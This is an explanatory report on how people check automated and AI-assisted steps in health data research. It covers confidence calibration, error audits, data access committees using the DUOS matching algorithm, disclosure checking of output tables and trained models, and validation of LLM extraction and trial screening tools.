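Other models' confidence matches their accuracy much more closely. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), two models extracted facts for clinical risk scores, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 1.4 and 4.8 percentage points. The researchers then adjusted the confidence scores using a sample with known answers, which reduced both gaps to 0.2 points. A team can do something similar by having people check a few hundred outputs, grouping those outputs by confidence, and replacing each group's stated confidence with its measured accuracy.

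Recalibration may give reviewers more work. After *RadAnnotate* (2026) recalibrated a program that labels radiology reports, the program accepted 20% fewer reports automatically. Its labels for the accepted reports matched the correct labels better, with a score of 0.890 instead of 0.865.

#### Learning from the reviewers' corrections

A team can also ignore the model's confidence and estimate *p* from how often reviewers have corrected similar outputs. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A language model classified each change in a patient's drugs as the start of a new line of treatment or a continuation of the old one. Cancer researchers use these lines to select patients for studies.

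Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten changes of one type and judged nine of them to be new lines. The model had classed six of the ten as new lines, all correctly, and four as continuations, three of them wrongly. To estimate the chance that its next "continuation" is wrong, the method starts with how often this type of change is a new line. It adds one imaginary case on each side to avoid extreme values, giving (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. It then counts this starting estimate as four cases and combines it with the three corrections out of four:

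(3 + 4 × 0.83) / (4 + 4) ≈ 0.79

If the model next answers "new line", the chance of error is (0 + 4 × 0.17) / (6 + 4), or about 7%. With a threshold of 8.5%, a clinician would check the continuation and accept the new line.

Oni and colleagues ranked whole patients by combining the estimates for all of a patient's changes. In their simulations, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the share of all patients with an uncorrected error to 5%. They had to review 62.2% when patients were chosen by the model's own confidence, and 81.9% when patients were chosen at random. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors. The simulations assume that clinicians are always right, so a project whose reviewers make mistakes should expect a smaller benefit.

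### Auditing what nobody reviewed

A program can make the same mistake thousands of times with high confidence, and reviewing only uncertain cases won't catch it. The team also needs to check a random sample of the outputs it accepted without review. Taking the first 300 notes in a file isn't random sampling, because they may all come from one ward.

Suppose a nurse reads 300 random notes and finds no wrong labels. If 1% of all labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of notes.

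An error rate of 1% in two million notes would still mean 20,000 wrong labels. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the nurse would have to read about 3,000 notes without finding an error. If she finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

She also has to recognise the errors. If she notices only half, a clean sample of 300 notes supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate. If the sample contains 75 notes from each of the four hospitals, the limit for any one hospital is about 4% even if she notices every error, so a serious local problem could go undetected.

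When an audit finds errors, the team should look for a common cause before correcting the individual notes. If the team changes the program, it needs to check a new sample, because the change may have fixed only the errors it had already seen.

### Grounds for overriding an output

A reviewer who disagrees with an output should be able to say why. Most good overrides rest on one of four grounds:

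- **A fact the model lacked.** The professor's broken leg is the classic case, and the ibuprofen that a patient bought at a supermarket is another.
- **Use outside the model's scope.** A kidney model that developers trained on adults may be useless for a nine-year-old.
- **A faulty input.** Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, in different units. A normal result of 88 micromoles per litre would look like catastrophic kidney failure if the program read it as milligrams per decilitre.
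- **A conflict of values.** The model may be right that antibiotic B is safer for the kidneys, but a patient may accept more risk for a faster cure.

A faulty input or a use outside the model's scope probably affects other patients too, so the reviewer should report it to someone who can stop the program. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides one AI output, and a hospital committee restricts the system to certain patient groups. If the reviewer overrides an output because of a conflict of values, the team shouldn't count the override as a model error, because the prediction may have been correct.

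A reviewer who can't give a reason for overriding an output may still be right. The team could have a second person review the case before the override takes effect, rather than forbidding it or accepting it on a hunch.

Gaube and colleagues recommend documenting the reasons for decisions so that others can audit them. A useful record of each review would include the program's version, its output and confidence, the reviewer's decision, and the reason and evidence for any override. The team should later add what turned out to be true. It should also keep records of reviews that didn't change the output, because it can't calculate *d* or *w* from the overrides alone.

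Some outcomes will remain unknown. If a pharmacist orders tests for a patient whom the model rated as low risk, the results will show whether she was right to override it. But if she cancels tests for a patient it rated as high risk, nobody may notice the kidney damage, and her overrides will look more accurate than they were.

### What expected loss leaves out

The formula minimizes the total loss, regardless of who bears it. Suppose the program mislabels 9% of notes from a large hospital and 12% from a small one. The nurses know the large hospital's abbreviations and correct 80% of its errors, but only 50% of the small hospital's. Under the thresholds worked out earlier, the nurses should read the large hospital's notes, because 9% is above its threshold of 8.5%, and skip the small hospital's, because 12% is below its threshold of 13.5%.

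After the review, about 3.6% of the large hospital's labels are wrong, compared with 12% of the small hospital's. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to more than 8, and the hospital with the less accurate program gets no help. The team could hire a nurse who knows the small hospital's notes. If she corrected 80% of errors there, its error rate would fall to about 4.2%. If the team can't find anyone, it could set a maximum error rate for each hospital and pay for the extra reviews needed to meet it.

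Deferral systems can cause the same kind of unfairness if reviewers are biased against a group. Madras and colleagues addressed this by penalizing differences in error rates between groups during training, though they note that fairness constraints can reduce accuracy.

The formula also gives no weight to a patient's wish to be heard. If the kidney model's rating of a woman has only a 3% chance of being wrong, the formula doesn't justify a review, even if she has asked for one. She may know something that would change the estimate, but she should get a hearing either way. The hospital should set aside review time for these requests first and use the rest for uncertain cases.

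## Who decides which researchers get health data and which results may leave?

A data custodian, the organisation that holds a set of health records, decides before each study starts whether the researchers may have the data. Later, it decides which of their results may leave the secure data environment. Programs now help with both decisions. But a custodian might receive 40 requests in a month, far fewer than the two million notes in the invented antibiotic study, so a person can usually look at every one.

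### What the participants agreed to

A data access committee checks that the researcher is qualified, that the project has ethics approval and that the proposed research fits the data's permitted uses (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*).

The permitted uses come from consent forms, which can be hard to interpret. Someone who gave blood in 2006 may have agreed to research on "diabetes and related conditions", and a committee must now decide whether kidney failure is related. Committees also disagree about what a ban on "commercial use" means, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021). Some think it excludes companies, and others think it excludes any commercial purpose. Under the first reading,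 a university could use the data to develop a kidney test for sale, but a company could not use it for basic research. The second reading would reverse both decisions.

Unclear terms can also make a committee too cautious. Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* describes data "unnecessarily locked down", which delays or prevents research.

The genomic data alliance GA4GH approved a shared vocabulary for these terms, the Data Use Ontology (DUO), in 2019. DUO had 25 terms in June 2021. Some are permissions, such as "general research use", "health or medical or biomedical use" and "disease specific research". The others are modifiers, which narrow a permission or add a condition to it, for example by excluding for-profit use.

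The permissions form a hierarchy. Research on one disease is a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. A program can therefore work out that a dataset open to all health research is also open to a study of kidney disease.

By February 2021 custodians had labeled more than 200,000 datasets with DUO terms, but all except about 2,500 belonged to one Japanese network of biobanks, which counts each sample as a dataset.

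### One request, four datasets

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to compare data requests with consent terms. Suppose the antibiotic team wants to know whether an inherited weakness makes antibiotic A more dangerous to some people's kidneys. It needs genetic data and finds four suitable datasets.

The lead researcher describes her purpose in DUO terms. She chooses "disease specific research", adds the code for kidney disease from a standard catalogue of diseases, and states that her university is a non-profit. The algorithm then compares her codes with those on each dataset.

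| What participants allowed | Algorithm's proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General research | Approve | Kidney disease research is a kind of general research |
| Health research by non-profit organisations | Approve | The purpose and the university both qualify |
| Research on diabetes only | Reject | Kidney disease is not a kind of diabetes |
| Research on "kidney health" | None | The catalogue has a code for kidney disease but not for kidney health |

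A data access committee reviews these proposals and decides. According to Lawson's *Next Generation Data Access Models*, DUOS also lets committee members judge whether the codes fairly translate the original wording. Without that check, a coding mistake would carry through to the proposal. For example, if someone had coded "diabetes only" as "health research", the algorithm would have proposed giving the team data that the participants never offered it.

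The program saves a committee member time on the easy requests, but she still has to decide the ones that need interpretation. She could probably confirm the first two proposals in a few minutes. For the diabetes dataset, she might suggest that the team reapply to study how antibiotic A affects people with diabetes, and then judge whether that counts as diabetes research. For the last dataset, she would have to read the consent form.

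### What agreement with a committee shows

*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) reports the published test of DUOS, which used selected datasets from the Broad Institute. The researchers could code 118 of 123 sets of data use terms (96%) and all 52 research proposals. The algorithm's decision agreed with the committee's in every case.

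Later accounts give slightly different figures. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues report agreement on all 51 requests, while Australian BioCommons' *Data Access Committee Management*, a guide for people who run these committees, puts agreement at over 90%.

Even with perfect agreement on 52 requests, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of thumb for error-free samples. A committee that handles 1,000 requests a year might then see up to about 60 wrong proposals. This estimate assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test, which is doubtful for a committee with older consent forms or more unusual requests.

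To test whether an algorithm can protect participants, a custodian also has to include many requests that should be refused. If a committee approves every request in the test, a program that approves everything will match its decisions perfectly.

Agreement between the algorithm and the committee also does not show that either decision was right. This kind of test uses the committee's own judgment as the standard, so if the committee misreads a consent form and the algorithm repeats the mistake, the result counts as a success. Committees disagree about "commercial use", so an algorithm that matches the Broad Institute's committee will contradict some others.

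Much of the judgment also happens before the algorithm runs, when someone decides that a consent form means "health research, non-profit only". Checking a request against that code is simple logic, so the program is unlikely to get it wrong. The test is better evidence that people can translate most consent forms into codes than that a program can replace a committee.

### Coding the consent terms at NIH

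The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of the country's medical research, has a far larger and older collection. Its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) held 2,425 studies in October 2021. NIH divides each study's participants into consent groups by the data uses they allowed, and the database had about 3,600 such groups.

Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, tried to translate every group's terms into DUO by hand and could code 91%. About 5% more were unclear, so they asked five experts, mostly chairs of NIH data access committees, whose answers raised the total to 93%. The project accompanied an NIH pilot of DUOS but tested only the coding and didn't compare any access decisions.

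The researchers could code another 3% only in part. For instance, they had a code for brain disease but none for "brain health". A further 112 groups didn't fit at all. Many of these groups' terms named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, or a loose family of disorders, such as those affecting the face and skull. Others named a condition that isn't a disease, such as premature birth.

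The researchers could code 98% of the groups at NIH's cancer institute but 87% of those at its genome institute, so a custodian can't assume the 93% will hold for its own data. It could check by having two people separately code a hundred of its consent forms and counting how often they choose the same terms.

Coding an old consent form means reinterpreting a document after the participant has signed it, and many participants will be impossible to ask. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues think the institution that collected the data should ideally confirm the codes. They suggest NIH could follow a process it once used for summary results from genetic studies, which gave institutions a deadline to mark results as sensitive and defaulted to open sharing if they didn't reply.

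That default would be a poor choice for individual records, because an administrator who missed an email would in effect have decided how thousands of people's DNA could be used. Sending requests for unconfirmed datasets to the committee by default would be safer. New studies can avoid the problem by putting DUO terms in the consent form, so that participants can read them before they sign.

### What committee members think

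*A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) draws on 13 interviews in 2022 with 17 committee members from seven countries. Most of the members' committees reviewed requests by hand, using application forms of 3 to 18 pages.

The members liked the idea of a program that checks for missing documents, confirms who the applicant is and compares the request with the consent terms. One said that requests took too long because nine people, all directors or professors, had to read them. In a separate survey, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, committee members most often named better record keeping as a benefit of software (86%). Consistency came next (71%), ahead of speed (63%).

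All the interviewed committee members rejected full automation. Some doubted that a program could judge sensitive requests, which may require knowledge of the culture and circumstances in which people gave their data. One said their committee includes members of the community for this reason, and another said that some information doesn't "neatly fit into check boxes". For example, a study of alcohol use in a small Indigenous community might satisfy every code on the dataset and still harm the community.

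These opinions come from committee members with an interest in keeping their role and don't show that committees catch harmful requests. However, two people on the interviewing team worked at the Broad Institute, which makes DUOS, and the researchers acknowledge that members may have tailored their answers to please the interviewers. That would presumably have made members sound more favorable to automation, so their unanimous refusal is probably sincere.

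The members' worry about harmful research is realistic. Researchers who request controlled data from NIH have to explain their goals and promise to avoid stigmatizing research. Bioethics Today's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* discusses a case in which these safeguards were not enough, and cites a New York Times investigation that found significant weaknesses in NIH's oversight. An algorithm that compares an applicant's stated purpose with the consent terms gives no protection if the applicant misstates that purpose. A committee that reads only the application may not do much better, so the custodian also has to monitor what researchers do with the data.

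Several of the interviewed members said better access systems were a low priority for their institutions. One thought this would change only after "something bad" happened.

### How far DUOS had got by 2026

In 2023, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues planned to automate NIH data requests gradually, starting with data that participants had released for general research. This was a sensible start because about 1,400 consent groups had such terms, and a wrong match is unlikely when nearly any research is allowed.

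NIH's documents from 2026 still describe DUOS's matching algorithm as advisory. AnVIL, a repository of genomic data, was the first at NIH to adopt DUOS. In February 2026, a second repository, the SCHARE Data Repository, was preparing to use it. NIH's *Mini Supporting Statement A* (2026) says committees there can use the matching algorithm "to advise their decision". NIH expected about 100 requests a year, or two a week. A committee can easily read that many, so letting the algorithm decide alone would save little time.

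Automation would save more at dbGaP, but people still review the requests there. An official at the researcher's institution must approve each application before a committee of federal employees decides on it, according to NIH (2026). Approval lasts a year, and researchers who want to continue must report on their progress, publications and any security incidents, which gives NIH another chance to notice a mistake.

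DUOS has spread slowly elsewhere for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Data Access Committee Management Systems*, Carnuccio, Cowley and colleagues (2023) evaluated it for a group of Australian genome centres and called its matching algorithm sophisticated. But they chose REMS, a Finnish system that passes each application to the data's owner for a decision. DUOS ran only on the Broad Institute's service in the United States, its access agreement followed US law, and applicants needed an account that many Australian researchers couldn't get. It was also designed for one committee per organisation, though several of the centres had more.

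### How a table can identify someone

The antibiotic team has finished its analysis and wants to release this table for the smallest of its four hospitals.

| Age of patients on antibiotic A | Lost kidney function | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 64 | 14 | 402 | 416 |
| 65 to 94 | 31 | 615 | 646 |
| 95 and over | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 47 | 1,017 | 1,064 |

A neighbour who knows that a 97-year-old woman took antibiotic A at this hospital can now tell that her kidneys were damaged. The table contains no names, but it shows kidney damage in both patients in her age group.

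A rule that blocks counts below ten would hide the bottom row of patients, but anyone could still subtract 14 and 31 from the column total of 47 and get 2. The team could instead merge the two oldest groups, giving 33 patients aged 65 and over who lost kidney function and 615 who didn't. This version is safe by itself, but if the team published the figures for patients aged 65 to 94 last month, a reader can subtract 31 from 33 and recover the 2.

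A minimum count also misses some unsafe tables. Suppose 12 patients over 90 took the drug at another hospital and all 12 lost kidney function. The count is above ten, but anyone who knows one of these patients can learn from the table that they lost kidney function. The same rule could block harmless numbers, such as the four hospitals used in the study. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* reports that the minimum differs between data services, so a table that one service blocks may pass at another.

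Custodians can treat such limits as fixed rules or as starting points for a checker's judgment. The Bennett Institute's *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) calls the second approach principles-based. It takes longer and requires trained checkers, but it lets them approve an unusual result that is safe in its context. A checker could allow a count of four hospitals and question a count of 12 patients over 90.

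### Two people check every release

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing the health records of patients in England. Researchers first check their own results and explain what each file shows. Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, two trained checkers then examine the files independently. They approve a file, approve it subject to changes or reject it. They may reject outright a table of results for individual doctors' practices, which the platform's policy doesn't allow researchers to release.

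Output checking is a manageable amount of work. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with monthly numbers rising from under 10 to more than 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 91% of requests within a week. Of the 75 reviews they timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. The institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks still took under 30 minutes.

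Even if two checkers each spent half an hour on each of the 40 requests in a month, they would need 40 hours in total, or about one person's working week. That is little time for checking decisions that nobody can reverse. Other services may need more time, since they might have bigger outputs or researchers who prepare them less carefully.

None of these figures measures how often an unsafe table gets through. OpenSAFELY could find out by planting unsafe tables in the queue, including some that are unsafe only when combined with an earlier release.

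Two checkers help most when they make different mistakes. If each catches 80% of unsafe tables and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if neither looks at what the team released last month, both will miss the subtraction that reduces 33 to 2.

*Operations in Output checking*, a summary of good practice for these services, also recommends two checkers, one after the other. It advises custodians to check outputs unless they have very good reasons not to, and to encourage random checks if they are short of staff. With random checks, however, any unsafe table outside the sample would still be released.

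Under the same guidelines, checkers should not assess the quality of the research. If the antibiotic team's program misread thousands of notes and made antibiotic A wrongly appear safe, the table could still pass every disclosure check, so someone has to test the study's programs separately.

### What the software can check

UK data services usually have two experts check outputs, which is costly and can delay research, according to DARE UK's *SACRO*. The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project aims to reduce that work. It builds on ACRO, a tool researchers use while they analyse the data.

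Using ACRO, the antibiotic team would make its table with a modified version of the usual command. The tool counts the patients in each cell, compares the counts with the custodian's limits and marks the table as passing, failing or needing review. The researcher can hide the failing cells, or ask for an exception and give a reason. A checker then reviews the tool's findings and the researcher's explanation alongside the table, and decides whether to release it.

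ACRO can examine details that the checker doesn't see, such as how many patients an average came from. An average age of 71 looks harmless, but if it came from only one patient, it reveals that patient's age. ACRO also warns the researcher immediately, so she can fix the table before it reaches the queue.

A tool that examines one table at a time can't detect what someone could learn by subtracting last month's table from this month's. It also can't take into account that everyone in a small town has heard of a particular accident. The checker needs to concentrate on these problems, but a row of green "pass" labels might tempt her to skim.

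Checkers have been slow to give up manual review. The Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) describes an early demonstration that used a separate program, Cantabular, to apply written rules to tables. The institute later helped develop SACRO's tools, according to the project's technical report, *SACRO* (2023). OpenSAFELY still has two people check every release.

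The UK Data Service, which holds sensitive data for researchers, was checking every output by hand when it began a pilot of semi-automated checking in August 2025. According to the service's *SOCRATES*, the pilot was planned to end in October 2026 and would produce evidence on how services could adopt the tools. No one seems to have published figures yet on how many unsafe outputs the checking tools ACRO and SACRO miss, or how many safe ones they flag. Until someone does, a custodian can justify using the software to help its checkers but not to replace them.

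A custodian could collect this evidence with few resources. For three months, it could run the tool on every request without showing the output to the checkers, then compare the tool's decisions with theirs. An experienced third person would settle the disagreements. The custodian could also plant tables with known problems to find out what both the tool and the checkers miss.

### Releasing a trained model

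Services for sensitive data have traditionally released only summaries, such as tables, graphs and statistical models, according to *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*. A machine-learning model is harder to check. The antibiotic team's kidney model, for example, was trained on individual patients' data and may contain information specific to one of them.

How hard a model is to check depends on its type. If it is a simple formula with 12 weights, a checker can read them all. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and one branch might read "over 95, smallest hospital, antibiotic A: 100% risk". That branch describes the same two patients as the table, and a checker could spot it if the tree is small. Some methods store patients' records in the model file because they make predictions by looking up similar past cases.

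A neural network might contain ten million numbers, none of which means anything to a reader, so the team has to test the network by attacking it. In one common test, the team checks whether an outsider could tell that a particular patient's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so the team takes 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 others, and uses a program to guess which are which from the model's confidence. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so if the program is right 70% of the time, the model is leaking information.

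The harm from such a leak depends on the dataset. Someone who finds out that a woman's record helped to train the kidney model learns that she took one of two common antibiotics at one of four hospitals. If the same kind of model had been trained only on records of people with HIV, the leak would reveal her diagnosis. Passing one test also doesn't rule out a cleverer attack after the model has left.

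OpenSAFELY may refuse to release a risk prediction model if the files are too large for checkers to assess properly, according to its *Policies for researchers*. Researchers must also say whether they intend to use the model in clinical practice. The size rule will block some harmless models, but without it checkers would be approving files they can't properly examine.

SACRO's current phase includes tools for measuring these risks, and DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* says the support starts at the beginning of a project. If the antibiotic team learns in its first month that a neural network may never be approved for release, it can choose the formula with 12 weights or plan to limit what the network memorizes, whereas after two years of work it could only contest the checkers' decision.

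The team could also leave the model inside the environment and let hospitals send it patients' details and receive scores. The custodian would then control who uses the model and could switch it off. Outsiders could still try to extract information by sending thousands of queries, so the custodian would need to limit and monitor them.

### Which decisions can pass by rule, and who answers for them

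The case for letting a program decide who gets data differs from the case for letting it decide which results may leave, mainly because the custodian can reverse only some mistakes.

| Decision | What a program can settle | What still needs a person | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for data with broad, clearly coded terms | Whether the stated purpose fits the consent | In current practice, the approval | The committee, and the researcher's institution if it vouched for her |
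| Request with vague terms or a sensitive purpose | Whether the form is complete | What the consent means and who the research could harm | The committee |
| Ordinary table | Whether any count is too low | Links with earlier releases, and the release itself | The checkers, and the researcher if she described the table wrongly |
| Trained model | How well known attacks work on it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The custodian |

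A custodian could reasonably let a program approve requests for general research data if the researchers work inside a secure data environment. If the program approves a request by mistake, the custodian can close the researcher's account, and any results still have to pass an output check. A committee could review a random sample of the approvals and any refusal that an applicant disputes. Automatic approval wouldn't be safe where researchers download their own copies, as many still do according to Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, because the custodian can't be sure of getting them back.

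Before results leave, a program can safely block a table, because a checker can overrule a wrong block. For now, it makes sense for a person to release tables, since the checks take minutes and there is little evidence about what the software misses.

Responsibility for a data request begins with whoever vouches for the researcher. With a DUOS "Library Card", an institution authorises a researcher in advance, so she can apply for data without a new signature each time. NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, hopes this will shorten reviews. But the official who signed may never see the request that causes trouble. An institution that issues these cards should keep a list of the data each researcher has obtained, and withdraw the card when she leaves or breaks the terms.

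Services also differ on how independent a checker must be. OpenSAFELY uses its own trained checkers. In *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, a "project controller", usually appointed by the study's chief investigator, approves each file before it leaves. A project controller probably knows the data better than an outside checker and may notice that a harmless-looking figure describes a single family. But a controller who also works for the chief investigator may find it hard to refuse a table that the investigator urgently needs for a paper.

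ERICA makes it easy to find out who approved what. Researchers must declare that they have protected patients' identities, and the system logs each approval and keeps a copy of every file that leaves. If the table with two patients over 95 got out, the hospital could see which figures had left and who had approved them, and could contact the patients.

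## How are automated steps inside a health data study checked?

Output checkers don't judge whether a result is correct, so the study team has to find mistakes earlier, while its programs are reading notes, choosing patients and running analyses. How people check a program depends on the task. For analysis agents, there is so far more advice on how to check them than there are examples of people doing it.

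| Task | What the program decides | What a person checks | What happens on disagreement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from records | What each note says | Usually a sample | A discussion or a third reader settles it | Published practice |
| Finding patients for a trial | Whose charts staff will read | The patients it proposes | Staff drop the patient | Published practice, including a randomised trial |
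| Processing side-effect reports | The details of each report, and which reports are duplicates | Anything from every output to very few | The person's correction stands | Practice and pilots, with guidance from 2025 |
| Running a whole analysis | Each step from question to result | Changes to what the study measures, and in whom | The analysis stops, or continues with a weaker claim | Mostly a proposal from 2026 |

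### Extracting facts from records

To find out how often a program misreads notes, a team compares the program's answers with a set of correct ones. Teams usually get these through double abstraction, in which two people separately read the same record and fill in the same form. If their answers differ, they discuss the case or a third person decides, which is called adjudication.

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* used this method to test a model that filled in a clinical registry. Experienced abstractors gave two answers to each of 4,715 questions. The two answers agreed for about 98% of questions, and the abstractors reconciled the rest. In the main test, the model matched 87% of the agreed answers exactly. Its accuracy averaged 96.1% on whether a patient had a particular drug or event, but 62.0% on when an event happened. The invented antibiotic study's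 team would learn little from the overall figure, because their study depends on timing: the drug can't have caused kidney damage that began before the first dose.

A method that takes less work is to show a doctor the program's answer next to the text. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset built from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors reviewed a sample this way. Each of 121 cases had one reviewer, and each of another 50 had two. The doctors didn't correct the mistakes they found, so the sample is still representative of the rest of the dataset.

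A reader who sees the program's answer first may be influenced by it and may overlook a fact that the program left out. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports* avoided this by having two people label 500 reports without seeing the model's output. Neither was a radiologist, but they followed guidelines written with radiologists' help, and a radiologist guided the discussion when they disagreed.

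Showing reviewers the model's answer makes more sense when the aim is to build the database rather than to measure the model. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each extracted data on ten patients by hand. For ten more, they corrected a model's answers, each linked to its supporting passage. Correcting the model's answers was faster and more accurate than extracting the data by hand. With only four clinicians, though, the result may depend partly on which clinicians took part.

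#### Measuring agreement

Two readers can agree often by chance if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two doctors check the same 100 extractions and each marks three as wrong, but they never mark the same one. They still agree on 94 of the 100.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each doctor judges 97% of extractions correct and 3% incorrect, so by chance they would agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 94.2% of them. Kappa is therefore about −0.03, which means they agree no better than chance.

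*MIMIC-Note-Extract* reported Gwet's AC1 instead, because a high share of correct extractions inflates raw agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. Chance agreement here would be 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 5.8%, which gives an AC1 of 0.94.

Both calculations are correct. Kappa can be very low when errors are rare, even if the readers are careful, which is a good reason to use AC1. But these two doctors haven't agreed on a single error, and a score of 0.94 doesn't show that. A team should also report how many errors both readers found.

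#### When the human labels are unreliable

A program's measured accuracy can depend on which person the team compares it with. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), a model and two people looked for the names of research cohorts in 199 publication records. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses names or adds wrong ones. The model scored 0.82 against the first person and 0.65 against the second, and the two people scored only 0.69 against each other. Most of the names the model missed came from studies at the edge of the topic or outside it, where the people tended to include any name they saw. The study used published papers rather than patient records, but a phrase like "possible kidney disease" in a doctor's note leaves just as much room for disagreement.

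People also make plain mistakes. Blood (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, describes a test in which a language model extracted data for a hospital quality measure on sepsis. The model agreed with human abstractors in 90 of 100 cases. Experts reviewed the other ten and found that the abstractors had been wrong in four. A team that treated the human answers as correct would have counted all ten disagreements as model errors. Because the experts reviewed only the disagreements, any mistake that the model and the abstractors shared still counted as a success.

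Low agreement between people is also a warning that a model may do poorly. *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* found that models were worse at extracting facts that human abstractors agreed on less. The antibiotic team could have two nurses read 100 notes before it builds anything. If they disagree about when kidney damage began, the team needs to clarify its definition before working on a model.

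Hand-labeling takes so long that some researchers avoid it. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians who used an extraction tool called Libretto expected that someone would always have to double-check its output, but they preferred informal checks that quickly showed them how to improve their instructions to the model. These checks are sensible for that purpose, but they don't produce an error rate. A clinician who opens whichever charts come to mind may also miss the notes from a hospital where the program fails.

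### How a rare error can erase a finding

Suppose 10,000 patients took each antibiotic, and 310 of those on A and 240 of those on B lost kidney function. The team relies on the notes to find these cases. Most patients on A were at a hospital whose doctors use an abbreviation the program doesn't recognize, so it misses 30% of the cases on A and 10% of those on B. The team counts 217 cases on A and 216 on B, and reports that the two drugs are equally safe for the kidneys.

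Only 117 of the 20,000 labels are wrong, which makes the program 99.4% accurate. The mistakes don't affect those 117 patients' care, but doctors who read the study may give A to people who would have been safer on B.

If the program had missed 20% of cases on both drugs, the team would have counted 248 and 192. Both figures are too low, but A still looks worse, and by the same ratio as before. The comparison was distorted because the error rates differed between the drugs, so the team has to measure errors separately for each drug.

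The check also has to include patients whose notes the program labeled as clear. A nurse could review all 433 patients labeled as having lost kidney function and find every label correct, even though the program missed other cases. Those cases are among the remaining 19,567 patients, and she would find about six in a random sample of 1,000 of those patients. To find missed cases faster, the team could use blood tests to pick out every patient whose creatinine rose sharply but whose notes the program labeled as clear, and have the nurse read those notes first.

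### Finding patients for a trial

In trial recruitment, a program selects which patients' charts the staff will read. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls this the most mature use of AI at trial sites, and the evidence for it is better than for most other uses.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment* describes a study at the American hospital group that randomly assigned 4,476 possible participants in a heart failure trial to one of two screening methods. In one arm, staff read the patients' charts. In the other, a language-model tool called RECTIFIER screened the charts first, and staff briefly reviewed the patients it flagged as eligible. Other staff, who didn't know which method had selected a patient, then called to offer a place. The tool's arm had 458 eligible patients and 35 enrolments, compared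 with 284 and 19 in the manual arm.

Staff spent equal hours on each arm, according to Blood, who helped to lead the study. About 21% of the patients screened in each arm were eligible, which suggests that the tool helped mainly by getting through more charts. At that eligibility rate, the manual team had probably read only about 1,300 of its 2,234 charts. The tool therefore gave more patients a chance to take part, including many whose charts nobody would otherwise have opened. Blood and two other researchers own shares in a company called AIwithCare, but that could hardly have affected decisions made by people who didn't know which method had been used.

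The comparison doesn't show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER rejected, because staff reviewed only those it accepted. An invented trial with 1,000 charts shows the problem:

| | Really eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program proposes the patient | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program rejects the patient | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Staff read the 100 charts the program proposed, drop 20 patients and conclude that the program is right 80% of the time. Because they read only those charts, they can't tell that it also missed a third of the eligible patients.

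If staff also read 90 of the rejected charts, chosen at random, they would expect to find about four eligible patients. Finding four would suggest that there are roughly 40 in all 900, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 100. The team could also compare the program's decisions with doctors' referrals. If doctors had separately suggested 30 eligible patients and the program had rejected ten, the team would know something was wrong without reading any extra charts.

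Trial staff have a reason to worry more about patients the program wrongly accepts than about those it wrongly rejects. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites $25,000 in costs and up to 8.5 hours of staff time for a patient who fails formal screening in an early cancer trial. A wrongly rejected patient adds no visible cost to the trial, but she never hears about a treatment that might have helped her.

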